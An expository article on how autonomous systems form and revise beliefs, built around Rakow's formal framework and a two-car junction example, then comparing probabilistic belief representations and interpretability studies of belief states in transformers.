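# How autonomous systems form beliefs and act on them

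## The decision loop and the example of two cars

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides what to do next without a supervisor approving each step. A self-driving car is the usual example. To decide well, the car would need to know the state of its surroundings, but it never fully knows this. It computes an internal model of them from sensor readings, messages from other vehicles, and rules that engineers built into it, and it chooses its actions based on that model. Researchers call the model the system's *belief*, a technical term that doesn't imply the system has a mind. Astrid Rakow, a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg in Germany, has developed a formal theory of how such systems decide, and she explicitly sets aside free will and the capacity for reflection.

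An autonomous system observes its surroundings and updates its belief. Within that belief, it extrapolates where each of its options would lead and takes one that looks best. The action changes the surroundings, so the next observation depends partly on what the system has just done. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describes this as a feedback loop. An error at one step affects the steps that follow. If a car misreads a colour, it forms a false belief, chooses a manoeuvre based on that belief, and takes its next reading from a place where it would not otherwise have been. The loop can also repair an error if the car's movement gives it a better view.

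An autonomous system acts on beliefs because it has no access to the facts. Its sensors have limited reach and precision, and two sensors may disagree. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019) describes a car whose radar shows a fast vehicle approaching while its lidar, which measures with laser light, shows a slow one. The readings cannot both be right, and the car cannot tell from them alone which is wrong. Radio messages between vehicles add information, but the car's view of the rest of the traffic remains limited.

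A car's memory and computing power are also finite. Its surroundings are far more complicated than anything it can store, so its belief has to be an approximation. Rakow models an extreme case, in which an autonomous system chooses using only its present belief. That belief must already contain whatever the system needs from the past, and she describes the memory as "shifted" into the beliefs. The car also often has to act before it can get a missing fact. If it cannot find out whether the road ahead is slippery, it drives on anyway, because it cannot and should not stop abruptly.

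### The Oldenburg work

The theory has its roots in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from requirements written in temporal logic. In *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor* (2016), Damm, Finkbeiner and Rakow asked how much a designer must know about one component of a system to design another. One of their examples already has a car named ego, which changes lanes and, as a secondary objective, keeps its speed.

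Three years later the Oldenburg group turned to cars that may be wrong about each other. In the 2019 paper by Damm and colleagues, car A approaches an obstacle on a two-lane highway while car B comes up from behind in the neighbouring lane. A considers several possible worlds, each with its own past, present state and possible futures, and looks for a plan that reaches its goals in all of them. The plan may still fail in reality if A has misperceived something. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), a revised version from November of that year, shortens the formal part. Both versions analyse A's situation at a single moment and do not cover how its beliefs change over time.

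In 2022, Rakow defined *autonomous-decisive* systems, roughly those that always take an action their beliefs show to be best, and that do as well by it as a system that knows the truth. She also showed how to check at design time whether such a system is possible for a given task. In her 2023 report, she uses this framework to study which information is relevant. For example, a car nearing a pedestrian crossing has to slow down whatever the colour of the pedestrians' shirts. The number of pedestrians becomes relevant when the car is deciding whether to take a detour to save time, since a large group takes longer to cross. The example of two cars comes from the 2022 work and reappears in the 2023 report with small changes. For instance, the fast car becomes a "hasty" one.

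### Two cars at a junction

The road in the example consists of tiles. Ego, the autonomous system, starts at x = 1 in its own lane, y = 1, and drives towards higher values of x. Other, a car that Ego does not control, starts at x = 4 in the next lane, y = 2, and drives towards Ego. A side road branches off to Ego's left at x = 2. To enter it, Ego must cross Other's lane at the tile (2, 2), and it completes the turn when it reaches (2, 3).

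In each time step, both cars move simultaneously. Ego drives one tile forward and cannot stop. It can turn before moving only at x = 2. Other is either slow or fast, and its type does not change. A slow Other moves one tile per step. A fast Other moves two tiles in its first step and one tile in each later step.

Ego's distance sensor is broken, so Ego has no reading of where Other is. It knows its own position, and it has a colour sensor. Colour is a good clue, because in this small world red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. Unfortunately the colour sensor has a fault as well. When Other is two or more tiles away, counted along the road, the sensor shows red for blue and blue for red; at closer range it works. (Rakow is not quite consistent about this. In the one history she writes out in full, the colour stays correct after the cars have passed each other and are three tiles apart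 again. By then Ego has no choice left to make, so nothing hangs on it.)

Everything described in the last three paragraphs, including the faults, makes up the *design-time world*. This is the designers' model of the domain in which the system will work, perhaps drawn from databases of traffic scenarios and catalogues of tests. During design they treat it as the truth. Ego succeeds if it reaches its goals in the design-time world, even if its belief differs greatly from that world. Every result therefore holds only relative to the model. Rakow says that no world model will match reality, and she leaves the remaining gap to later stages of design.

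### States, goals and strategies

Formally, the design-time world is a graph. Each node is a state, labelled with what is true in it, such as "Ego at (1, 1), Other at x = 4, Other slow and blue, sensor shows red". Arrows lead from each state to the states that can follow. Since both cars move at once, each arrow is labelled with a pair of moves, one for Ego and one for its environment, which here consists of Other. From the state above, the pair "Ego one tile forward, Other one tile forward" leads to the state with Ego at (2, 1) and Other at x = 3. Logicians call this kind of graph a labelled Kripke structure. For technical reasons, Rakow requires an arrow for every pair of moves at every state, including moves that are impossible there, such as a turn at x = 1. The arrows for impossible moves lead to a dead-end state labelled "undef".

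A path through the graph that never ends is a run. A car that has no tile left to drive to simply stays put, so runs can go on for ever. To state what a run should be like, Rakow uses linear temporal logic, of which three operators matter here. "Always p", written □p, is true if p holds in the present state and every later one. "Eventually p", written ◇p, is true if p holds now or at some later point. "Next p", written X p, is true if p holds in the state that comes immediately after. With xₑ and yₑ for Ego's position and xₒ for Other's, Ego's goals in order of priority are:

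1. no disabled move: □ ¬undef
2. no collision: □ (xₑ = 2 ∧ yₑ = 2 → xₒ ≠ 2)
3. the turn: ◇ (yₑ = 3)

The second formula means that whenever Ego is on the tile (2, 2), the only place where the two cars can meet, Other is not at x = 2. The goals do not use "next", but it is the natural way to express rules about how the world behaves. For example, the rule that a slow car stays slow is □ (slow → X slow).

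How good a run is depends on how far down the list it gets before it misses a goal. A run that reaches the side road after a collision has achieved only the first goal, because the turn counts only if every goal above it is also met. Ego therefore cannot trade a small risk of collision for a large gain in time.

A *strategy* is a rule that gives Ego a move for every history it may have experienced. The contents of a history depend on what information the strategy can use. If the strategy could use Other's true type, the rule would be simple. Ego would drive forward, then turn if Other is fast and go straight if Other is slow. Ego's actual strategy has to use its beliefs instead, and how a belief determines an action takes longer to explain.

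### Other as an opponent

Ego does not choose Other's moves, so it needs some assumption about who does. Rakow treats a manoeuvre as a game between the system and its environment. A strategy achieves the goals down to a certain rank only if it does so no matter how the environment moves. Mathematically, that makes the environment an opponent, although nobody supposes that the oncoming driver is out to hit Ego. The convention is a way of demanding a guarantee, and it is also used outside Oldenburg. In the running example of *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), two vehicles approach an intersection, and the one the controller does not command may in general behave adversarially. The designer writes down assumptions about the environment, and the controller has to meet its guarantees only while those assumptions hold.

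Some such limit is necessary. Against an opponent who can do anything at all, a car could hardly ever promise to avoid a collision. In the two-car example the limits sit in the design-time world, where Other's type dictates every move it makes. All the opponent gets to decide is which type Ego meets. (The formal text needs a charitable reading at this point. Taken literally, a slow Other could attempt the two-tile move, which is impossible for it, and so drag the run into the dead-end state and ruin Ego's first goal whatever Ego did. Rakow evidently means that goal to rule out Ego's own impossible moves.)

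In their 2019 paper, Damm and colleagues made a milder assumption about the other driver. B has goals of its own, and if A believes that B also wants to avoid a crash, A can rely on B not to swerve into it. They treat only the rest of the environment as an adversary. Once B has no way to avoid a collision, for example because a broken-down car blocks its lane, A can no longer rely on B and has to expect anything.

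### Both cases, step by step

| | Other is slow (blue) | Other is fast (red) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ego (1, 1), Other x = 4; sensor shows red | Ego (1, 1), Other x = 4; sensor shows blue |
| After one step forward | Ego (2, 1), Other x = 3; sensor shows blue | Ego (2, 1), Other x = 2; sensor shows red |
| If Ego then turns | Ego (2, 2), Other x = 2: collision | Ego (2, 2), Other x = 1: clear |
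| If Ego then drives straight on | Ego (3, 1), Other x = 2: no collision, no turn | Ego (3, 1), Other x = 1: no collision, no turn |

Ego makes only one real decision in the manoeuvre, at x = 2, and the right choice depends on Other's type. The first move is the same in both columns because Ego cannot turn at x = 1. The third move hardly matters. If Ego has turned, it drives forward to (2, 3), and if it has gone straight on, it can no longer take the side road.

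If Other is slow, Ego can achieve at most the first two goals. If Ego turned, both cars would arrive on tile (2, 2) in the same step, and since Ego can neither wait nor turn anywhere else, it has to give up the turn. If Other is fast, Ego can achieve all three goals, because Other moves from (2, 2) to x = 1 in the same step in which Ego enters (2, 2). On a real road that would be alarmingly close, but the model registers positions only at the end of each step, and in the design-time world the turn is safe by definition. If Ego always drove straight on as a precaution, it would never cause a collision, but it would miss the turn every time Other is fast.

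In this run of the slow case, Ego trusts its colour sensor and has the rule about red and blue cars built in. It first sees red and believes that a fast car is approaching. It simulates its options under that belief, finds that driving forward and then turning would achieve everything on the list, and drives forward. This brings Other close enough for the sensor to work, and the next reading is blue. Ego drops its first belief, simulates again, finds that the turn would now end in a collision, and drives straight on. The false belief did no harm because driving forward was the right first move against either type of car. If the sensor had shown the wrong colour for one step longer, the same loop would have steered Ego into Other's path.

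## What a system's belief is

In the slow case, Ego first believes that a fast car is approaching. Besides the word "fast", this belief has to include Other's position, which Ego cannot measure, and the possible futures in which Ego tries out its moves.

### Alternative realities

*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) defines a belief as a set B = {r₀, …, rₙ} of the alternative realities that Ego currently considers possible. Each reality is a pair (W, S_c). W is a possible world, which here means a complete graph of states and arrows, like the design-time world, with its own initial states. S_c is the set of states in that graph where Ego may be now, each of which must be reachable from an initial state.

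Suppose Ego has driven one step and believes that Other is fast. Its belief contains a single reality, and the graph W begins like this:

- c₀, the initial state: Ego (1, 1), Other x = 4, fast and red
- c₀ → c₁, Ego drives forward: Ego (2, 1), Other x = 2
- c₁ → c₂, Ego turns: Ego (2, 2), Other x = 1
- c₁ → c₃, Ego drives straight on: Ego (3, 1), Other x = 1

The set S_c is {c₁}. The path from c₀ to c₁ is the believed past, c₁ is the believed present, and the paths that leave c₁ are the believed futures. If S_c were {c₀} in the same graph, Ego would believe that the manoeuvre was about to start.

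A further condition separates the past from the future. Rakow (2022) required that no initial state be reachable from a current one. Read strictly, this rules out the start of a manoeuvre, when the current state is itself initial. Her 2023 report gives a better condition, that no path may contain more than one current state. If Ego did not know whether it had made one move or two, it could not put both c₁ and c₂ into one S_c, because they lie on the same path. It would need two realities with the same graph, (W, {c₁}) and (W, {c₂}).

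The definition allows a belief to leave out the truth. At the start of the slow case, Ego's belief contains only a reality in which Other is fast. A belief can also be wrong about how the world works. As Rakow points out, a system may believe that its actions have effects they do not have, or that it is in a situation that cannot occur in the design-time world. The small graph above differs from the design-time world because its states record Other's colour but have no separate entry for what the sensor shows, so the sensor cannot be wrong in the graph's world.

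The designers decide which worlds Ego is able to represent. In the example, the road can be up to six tiles long, the junction can be at x = 2 or x = 3, and Other can start anywhere from x = 4 to x = 6. If the real junction were at x = 4, Ego would have no correct belief available, however good its sensors were. Rakow does impose two restrictions for simplicity: believed worlds may use only actions and propositions that also occur in the design-time world. (Her own example breaks the second one, since the design-time world has no propositions for Other at x = 5 or x = 6. She notes that both restrictions are easy to drop.)

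### Plain worlds, and knowledge

Logicians usually work with much simpler worlds. In the standard model, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), a world is a single node with a list of the facts that hold there. Arrows between nodes form an accessibility relation. An arrow from w to v means that an agent in w considers v possible. The agent in w believes whatever is true at every node that an arrow from w leads to.

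The start of the slow case needs only two nodes, w and v. The sensor shows red at both, but Other is slow at w and fast at v. Ego is at w, but the only arrow from w leads to v, so Ego believes that Other is fast. This false belief is possible because w has no arrow to itself. A model of knowledge gives every node an arrow to itself, because knowledge has to be true.

The node v has no past or future, so Ego cannot simulate a turn inside it. Ego can do so in Rakow's realities, but her framework leaves out beliefs about beliefs, which the standard model handles easily. With a second set of arrows for Other, logicians can express "Ego believes that Other believes there is a speed limit". Rakow omits such beliefs on the grounds that safety-critical systems usually rely on cautious approximations instead.

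In logics that combine knowledge with time, an agent knows a statement if it holds on every run of the true world that would have looked the same to the agent so far. This definition gives an odd result for the two cars. Because of the sensor's fault, a first reading of red occurs in the design-time world only when Other is slow. By this definition, Ego knows from its first reading that Other is slow, while believing that Other is fast. The reading carried enough information, but Ego misinterpreted it because its believed world left out the fault.

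Rakow uses an operator K to state what a belief contains. The formula K φ is true of a belief if φ holds on every run from the initial states of every reality in the belief. She reads it as "Ego believes that it knows φ", which allows for φ being false in the design-time world. K □ fast is true of Ego's belief at the start of the slow case.

### One situation in four forms

Robotics and AI have other ways to write down a belief. To compare them, suppose glare has blinded the colour sensor since the start. Ego has driven one step and is at (2, 1). It knows how each type of car moves, but not which type it has met. Its designers counted traffic and found that seven in ten oncoming cars are slow.

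| Form | Ego's belief at (2, 1) |
|---|---|
| Alternative realities | {(W_slow, {b₁}), (W_fast, {c₁})}, with Other at x = 3 in b₁ and at x = 2 in c₁ |
| Probability distribution over states | slow, xₒ = 3: 0.7; fast, xₒ = 2: 0.3 |
| Estimate with covariance | xₒ has mean 2.7 and variance 0.21 |
| Set of sentences | xₑ = 2; yₑ = 1; slow ∨ fast; ¬(slow ∧ fast); slow → xₒ = 3; fast → xₒ = 2 |

The set of alternative realities doesn't record how common slow cars are. It would be the same if 99 in 100 cars were slow. This matters little as long as Ego's goals require guaranteed success, because a turn that fails in one of the two realities is not guaranteed to succeed, however rare that reality is.

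Planners use this distribution in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model in which actions have random effects on a hidden state and the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. The agent's *belief state* gives the probability of each state, given everything the agent has done and observed. Ego combines its belief state with the model's transition probabilities to predict that a turn would end in a collision with probability 0.7. The planner normally takes the transition probabilities as given, so neither the predicted futures nor a mistake about what a turn does would be part of the belief.

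A distribution also needs numbers. Without a traffic count, Ego might assign 0.5 to each possibility, and those figures would look the same as if they came from a count of a thousand cars. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (Belle and Levesque, 2018) cites an old objection by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes that the information for such numbers is not ordinarily available. The paper's approach attaches weights to possible worlds. If a robot may be 2, 3, … or 11 units from a wall and each of these ten worlds has weight 0.1, its degree of belief that the distance is below 9 is 0.7. For continuous quantities, the approach integrates densities, where the older theory added up weights. The designer doesn't have to specify the weights completely, because the theory also accepts logical constraints that many distributions satisfy, so for Ego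 it would be enough to state that slow is more likely than fast.

The estimate with covariance comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a robot's state. The filter stores a mean for each quantity and a matrix that records how uncertain the values are and how their errors are correlated. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) gives the size of such a belief as (n² + 3n)/2 numbers for a state with n quantities. Ten quantities therefore need 65 numbers, whereas a full table with only ten possible values per quantity would need ten billion entries. Compactness matters on a small flying robot. The paper's method limits the probability that a quadrotor leaves a safe region and allows up to a thousand control decisions per second.

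This form assumes a bell-shaped distribution with one peak. Vahs and colleagues note that the bell shape is exact for linear systems and only an approximation for others. It suits Ego badly because the peak is at x = 2.7, where Other cannot be, and about 38 per cent of the probability falls between 2.25 and 2.75, in the gap between the two real possibilities.

Sentences can be as vague or as general as the designer likes. "Every red car is fast" covers cars that Ego has never encountered, and a list that does not mention the length of the road leaves it open. A list can even contain a contradiction, such as one sensor's report that Other is red and another's that it is blue. No possible world fits both reports if a car has only one colour. However, plain sentences do not express probabilities, and a system has to derive what follows from them. For example, the sentences in the table imply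 that Other is at x = 2 or x = 3, but Ego can use this only after some procedure has derived it.

### When does a machine have beliefs?

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat has beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, since anyone can understand how it works without doing so. McCarthy expected such ascriptions to be most useful for systems whose structure people only partly know.

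The philosopher John Searle rejected the whole approach because of the thermostat. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he objected that a theory which gives beliefs to a piece of metal on the wall misses what distinguishes minds from everything else. People can hold beliefs hesitantly or dogmatically, which a thermostat cannot do. McCarthy's position can withstand this objection, because he ascribed only three beliefs to the thermostat and no other features of a mental life. Rakow's definition draws a more useful line for engineering. A simple thermostat has a metal strip that bends with the temperature, but no model of what would happen if the heating stayed off. It registers only the present, so it contains no alternative reality.

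The philosopher Daniel Dennett looked only at a system's behaviour to decide whether it has beliefs. People can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics or its design. They can also take what he called the *intentional stance*, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers* (1981), he held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs in the full sense. Saying that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to remain there adds no predictive power, since physics already predicts that it will stay put. Attributing beliefs does help with a chess computer, because few people could predict its next move from its circuits, but many can do so by asking which move is good.

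The two cars show a problem with this view. Ego's false first belief in the slow case did not change any of its moves, so no one observing that run could tell which belief Ego held. Dennett could point to other situations, such as one in which Ego had to decide about the turn while Other was still far away, but what Ego would do there depends on its present internal state.

Ned Block raised a related objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations. It behaves intelligently, but Block denied that it has any intelligence. The usual answer is that no such table would fit into the universe, but Ego's one real decision needs a table of only two lines: "Red, then blue: straight on" and "Blue, then red: turn". A car that ran on those two lines would need no picture of Other.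 Rakow distinguishes such a car from one that decides by the content of its beliefs, and telling them apart requires looking inside the machine. A later section discusses this distinction.

### Belief states in trained transformers

Ego's beliefs are easy to inspect because engineers built them in. Nobody builds beliefs into a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. As it makes a prediction, each layer adds to the values in a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Researchers have tested whether those numbers contain a belief state in the POMDP sense.

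To study a network's beliefs, researchers use hidden Markov models, because they generate data for which the right belief is known. These are small machines that move at random between hidden states and emit tokens. One such machine emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and starts over. An observer who has seen no tokens gives each of the three positions in the cycle a probability of one third. After seeing "1, 0", the observer can rule out that the random digit comes next, and the other two positions have probability one half each. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The beliefs still differ, because after "1, 0" the observer needs only one more token to know the position from then on. A network that tracked only the odds of the next token would not need to distinguish the two beliefs.

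Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. They computed the correct belief after each sequence and used linear regression to predict it from the 64 numbers in the final layer. Plotted as points in a triangle, the correct beliefs form a fractal, and the regression's predictions reproduced it. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the predicted points all collapsed to the centre.

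In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token odds. Here the researchers measured how far apart the network places each pair of beliefs, and compared these distances with those between the correct beliefs and those between the next-token odds. The fit, measured by R² (1 is perfect, 0 is none), was 0.95 for the correct beliefs and only 0.31 for the next-token odds. So the network had kept distinctions that it did not need for its very next prediction, although the researchers found them only when they combined all the layers. A year later, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. In their account, the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, perform a partial version of Bayesian updating in parallel.

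These networks were trained only on the toy data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models trained on ordinary text. Without further training, they gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, a linear readout recovered the correct belief with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

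A successful readout does not prove that the model uses what the researchers read, so Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the belief. They changed the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief, and the model's prediction changed to match what that belief implied. Inserting an arbitrary belief there did not have this effect. This is much better evidence than the readout alone, but it has gaps. The odds of the next token are a linear function of the belief, so changing one also changes the other, and the experiments do not show whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. The team had also picked processes that the models could predict well.

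The result was weaker on text closer to real prose. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary prose while he nudged it, token by token, in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally changed to a neighbour. A small transformer trained on 400,000 of these documents encoded the correct belief about the direction with an R² of 0.49, and the readout identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving round the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first network's score therefore came from clues in the recent words, and only about 0.08 came from learning how the direction moves.

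A car in traffic has to keep track of several things at once, and the number of dimensions in a joint belief grows quickly with each thing added. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. A joint belief about them varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. The trained network used about 10, and larger networks with room for the joint belief gave similar results. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) found the same separation for two simulated agents that react to each other, as Ego and a more responsive Other would. A linear readout recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the prediction about 98 per cent of the way to what the new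 belief implied, though this kind of steering worked less well for some other processes.

All these experiments compare the network with the belief of an observer who knows the true process, so they work well for finding accurate beliefs but poorly for finding errors like Ego's. To detect that a car treats a faulty colour sensor as reliable, a researcher would have to guess the faulty model first and then compute the beliefs it would produce.

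The transformers also only predict, whereas Ego has to act. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts (2022) studied networks that learn to choose actions from incomplete observations. As the networks learned, their internal states carried more information about the correct belief for the variables that mattered to the task, and less information about irrelevant variables. Networks that carried more of the relevant information earned higher rewards.

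## Forming beliefs from observations and built-in knowledge

When Ego's colour sensor shows red, Ego believes that a fast car is approaching, although the reading contains no information about speed. Ego infers the speed from the colour using a rule that its designers built in. *Belief formation* is the step in which a system combines its observations with what it already takes to be known.

### From histories to beliefs

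Rakow defines belief formation as a function F:

F(history of observations, knowledge base) = belief

The history contains everything Ego has observed since the manoeuvre began. In the slow case, Ego's history after one move is "(1, 1) red; (2, 1) blue". The history keeps these readings even if Ego later concludes the sensor was wrong. The knowledge base is the set of Ego's hard beliefs at that moment. The output is one of the finitely many beliefs Ego can represent.

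The definition puts almost no limits on F. A belief formation could ignore the colour sensor or lag behind it. In her 2023 report, Rakow mentions a system that believes at each step what it observed two steps earlier. Much of the research on belief change starts from a principle that a rational agent should follow, such as giving up as few beliefs as possible. Rakow does without such principles because she wants to find out whether any way of forming beliefs would let a given system reach its goals.

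### The operators K and B

Engineers build some hard beliefs into the system, and it receives others during the mission from trusted sources such as a traffic control system. Rakow's examples include "In settled areas the speed limit is 50 km/h" and "I will be on the highway for the next 20 mins." The second expires, so the knowledge base can differ from one state of the design-time world to the next.

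Formally, a hard belief is a temporal logic formula with an operator in front of it. K φ means that φ holds on every run in every alternative reality. B φ, short for ¬K¬φ, means that φ holds on at least one run in at least one alternative reality, and Rakow reads it as "ego believes that φ is possible". The runs begin at the start of the manoeuvre for K and B, and at the current states for the variants Kᶜ and Bᶜ.

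When glare has blinded Ego's colour sensor, the belief Ego holds at (2, 1) contains two realities, one with a slow Other at x = 3 and one with a fast Other at x = 2.

| Formula | True of this belief? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K (slow ∨ fast) | yes | each reality has one or the other |
| K slow | no | Other is fast in one reality |
| B slow | yes | Other is slow in one reality |
| K (xₒ = 4) | yes | Other started at x = 4 in both |
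| Kᶜ (xₒ = 3) | no | Other is now at x = 2 in one reality |
| Bᶜ (xₒ = 3) | yes | Other is now at x = 3 in one reality |

The runs include every move Ego could make, even unwise ones. The formula B ◇(yₑ = 3), "Ego may reach the side road", is therefore true of this belief, and would still be true if every way there involved a collision.

### Rakow's knowledge base, statement by statement

Ego's designers gave it a wider range of worlds than it needs, with two possible places for the junction, three starting tiles and two types for Other, and two starting tiles for Ego. If the road ends at Other's starting tile and every combination is possible, there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 starting situations. (Rakow sketches only four set-ups, each with a slow or a fast Other. The full count makes it easier to see what each statement does.)

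| Hard belief | Formula | What it removes | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other is never beyond x = 4 | K □((xₒ ≠ 5 ∧ xₒ ≠ 6) ∨ undef) | all starts at x = 5 or 6 | 8 |
| 2. Ego can turn only at x = 2 | K □(xₑ ≠ 2 → (yₑ = 1 ∨ undef)) | junctions at x = 3 | 4 |
| 3. Ego started at x = 1 | K (xₑ = 1) | Ego's start at x = 2 | 2 |
| 4. Other's type never changes | K □((t → X(t ∨ undef)) ∧ (¬t → X(¬t ∨ undef))), for t = slow and t = fast | nothing so far | 2 |

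Statement 2 removes the junctions at x = 3 because K covers all of Ego's possible moves. In a world with a junction there, some run takes Ego to (3, 2), and that one run is enough to violate the formula. The addition "or undef" is there because every world contains the dead-end state for impossible moves, in which Ego has no position at all. Without it, statement 2 would fail on every run that ends in the dead end, and no belief could satisfy it. (In statement 1 the addition does no work, since Other is not at x = 5 or 6 in the dead end either.)

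Statement 3 has no "always", so it concerns only the first state of each run. It remains true of Ego's belief while Ego drives on, whereas Kᶜ (xₑ = 1) becomes false after one move. In another of Rakow's examples, Ego lacks statement 3 and is unsure where it started. When it sees red, its belief contains two realities with a fast car, one for each starting tile.

Statement 4 removes none of the 24 situations, because Other keeps its type in all of them. It would exclude a world in which a fast car turns into a slow one on the way. This exclusion matters once Ego's readings conflict.

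The two situations that remain differ in Other's type, and a fifth statement connects the type with the sensor:

□(fast ↔ redₚ) ∧ □(slow ↔ blueₚ)

The small p stands for "perceived". Ego is convinced that its sensor shows red whenever a car is fast and blue whenever a car is slow. (Rakow leaves out the K here, but evidently means it. In the small graphs that Ego believes in, the single entry for Other's colour has to stand for the perceived colour too.)

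This fifth statement is false in the design-time world, where the sensor first shows red when Other is slow, so no belief that satisfies it can include that world among its realities. The designers have excluded what they themselves treat as the truth. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, point out that models represent the limits of our knowledge as well as the knowledge itself. There are two models between Ego and the road, the designers' and Ego's own, and Ego's is wrong even when judged against the designers' model.

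Rakow calls F *knowledge-consistent* if every belief it returns satisfies the knowledge base of that moment. When the knowledge base contains all five statements, Ego can believe that the car is fast and red, believe that it is slow and blue, or consider both possible. Knowledge-consistency does not determine which of these Ego should believe after a given reading. Even a function that returned "fast and red" for every history would be knowledge-consistent, because the definition does not require beliefs to agree with the history.

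Designers who want a closer connection between beliefs and observations have to build it into the knowledge base. If the knowledge base contains Kᶜ redₚ at each state where the sensor shows red, every knowledge-consistent belief has to agree with the latest reading. Rakow describes the knowledge base as a means to anchor Ego's beliefs to the ground truth. For example, if Ego receives "K slow" at exactly those states where Other is slow, as it would from an outside source that never errs, it cannot mistake a slow car for a fast one.

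### How a second reading rewrites the past

With this knowledge base, Rakow works out what Ego believes after each reading. Ego trusts its sensor:

| History | Other at the start, as Ego believes | Other now, as Ego believes | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) red | fast, red, x = 4 | the same | no |
| (1, 1) blue | slow, blue, x = 4 | the same | no |
| (1, 1) red; (2, 1) blue | slow, blue, x = 4 | slow, blue, x = 3 | yes |
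| (1, 1) blue; (2, 1) red | fast, red, x = 4 | fast, red, x = 2 | yes |

In the slow case, Ego goes from the first row to the third. While it drives forward, it expects to find a fast red car at x = 2. When the sensor shows blue, F returns a belief whose single reality has no state in common with the old one. The first belief satisfied "K red" and the second satisfies "K blue", and both formulas describe the start of the manoeuvre. Ego now believes that Other was blue all along. The new belief contains no trace of the earlier one, and only the history shows that the sensor ever read red.

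The colour reading also changes where Ego believes the other car is. Ego cannot measure Other's position, so it derives the position from the type. When the type changes from fast to slow, Other's believed position changes from the expected x = 2 to x = 3.

Rakow has Ego accept the second reading because Ego considers more recent observations more reliable. The knowledge base doesn't require this, since Ego could also keep believing that Other is fast, or consider both realities possible, without violating any of the five statements. Trusting the newest reading happens to be right because the sensor works at close range, but Ego has no hard belief about the sensor's range.

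Under Statement 4, Ego is certain that a car's type never changes. Both of its beliefs satisfy that statement, since Other is fast from beginning to end in the first and slow from beginning to end in the second. Yet Ego's opinion of the type has changed from fast to slow within one step. Knowledge-consistency applies to each belief separately, not to the series, so Ego may change its mind about the type as long as it never believes that the type itself changes.

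In 2023, Rakow acknowledged that formulas with K and B cannot restrict how beliefs develop. She sketched an extended logic in which "next" and "until" refer to the sequence of beliefs. It could express, for example, that Ego keeps believing in a blue car until it believes in a red one. She left the study of such properties to future work. Designers would have to use them with care, because a rule that forbade Ego to revise its belief about the type would make its beliefs more orderly, but in the slow case Ego would keep its false first belief and turn into Other's path.

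### Weighing one reading against another

Up to this point, a reading has either kept a reality in Ego's belief or removed it. If Ego's belief consists of probabilities, a reading can also count as evidence without settling the question. The rule for this is Bayes' theorem. For a state s and an observation o,

P(s | o) = P(o | s) · P(s) / P(o)

P(s) is the probability of the state before the observation, and P(o | s) is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting this observation in that state. P(o) is the sum of P(o | s) · P(s) over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For two possibilities it is easier to work with odds:

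new odds of fast to slow = old odds × P(o | fast) / P(o | slow)

Belle and Levesque build the same rule into their logic of weighted worlds. Suppose their robot considers it equally likely that the wall is 2 or 3 units away. Its sonar, which has normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, gives a reading of 2. The logic multiplies each world's weight by the likelihood of the reading, 0.399 for the nearer wall and 0.242 for the farther one, and then divides by the sum of the weights. The robot's degree of belief that the wall is 2 units away rises to 0.62. Belle and Levesque also let the likelihood depend on other features of the world. In one of their specifications, the sonar's variance rises to 16 when the temperature falls below zero, and the same reading then raises the degree of belief only to 0.51. If the robot moves by an exact distance, each world's weight carries over unchanged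 to the world that results from the move.

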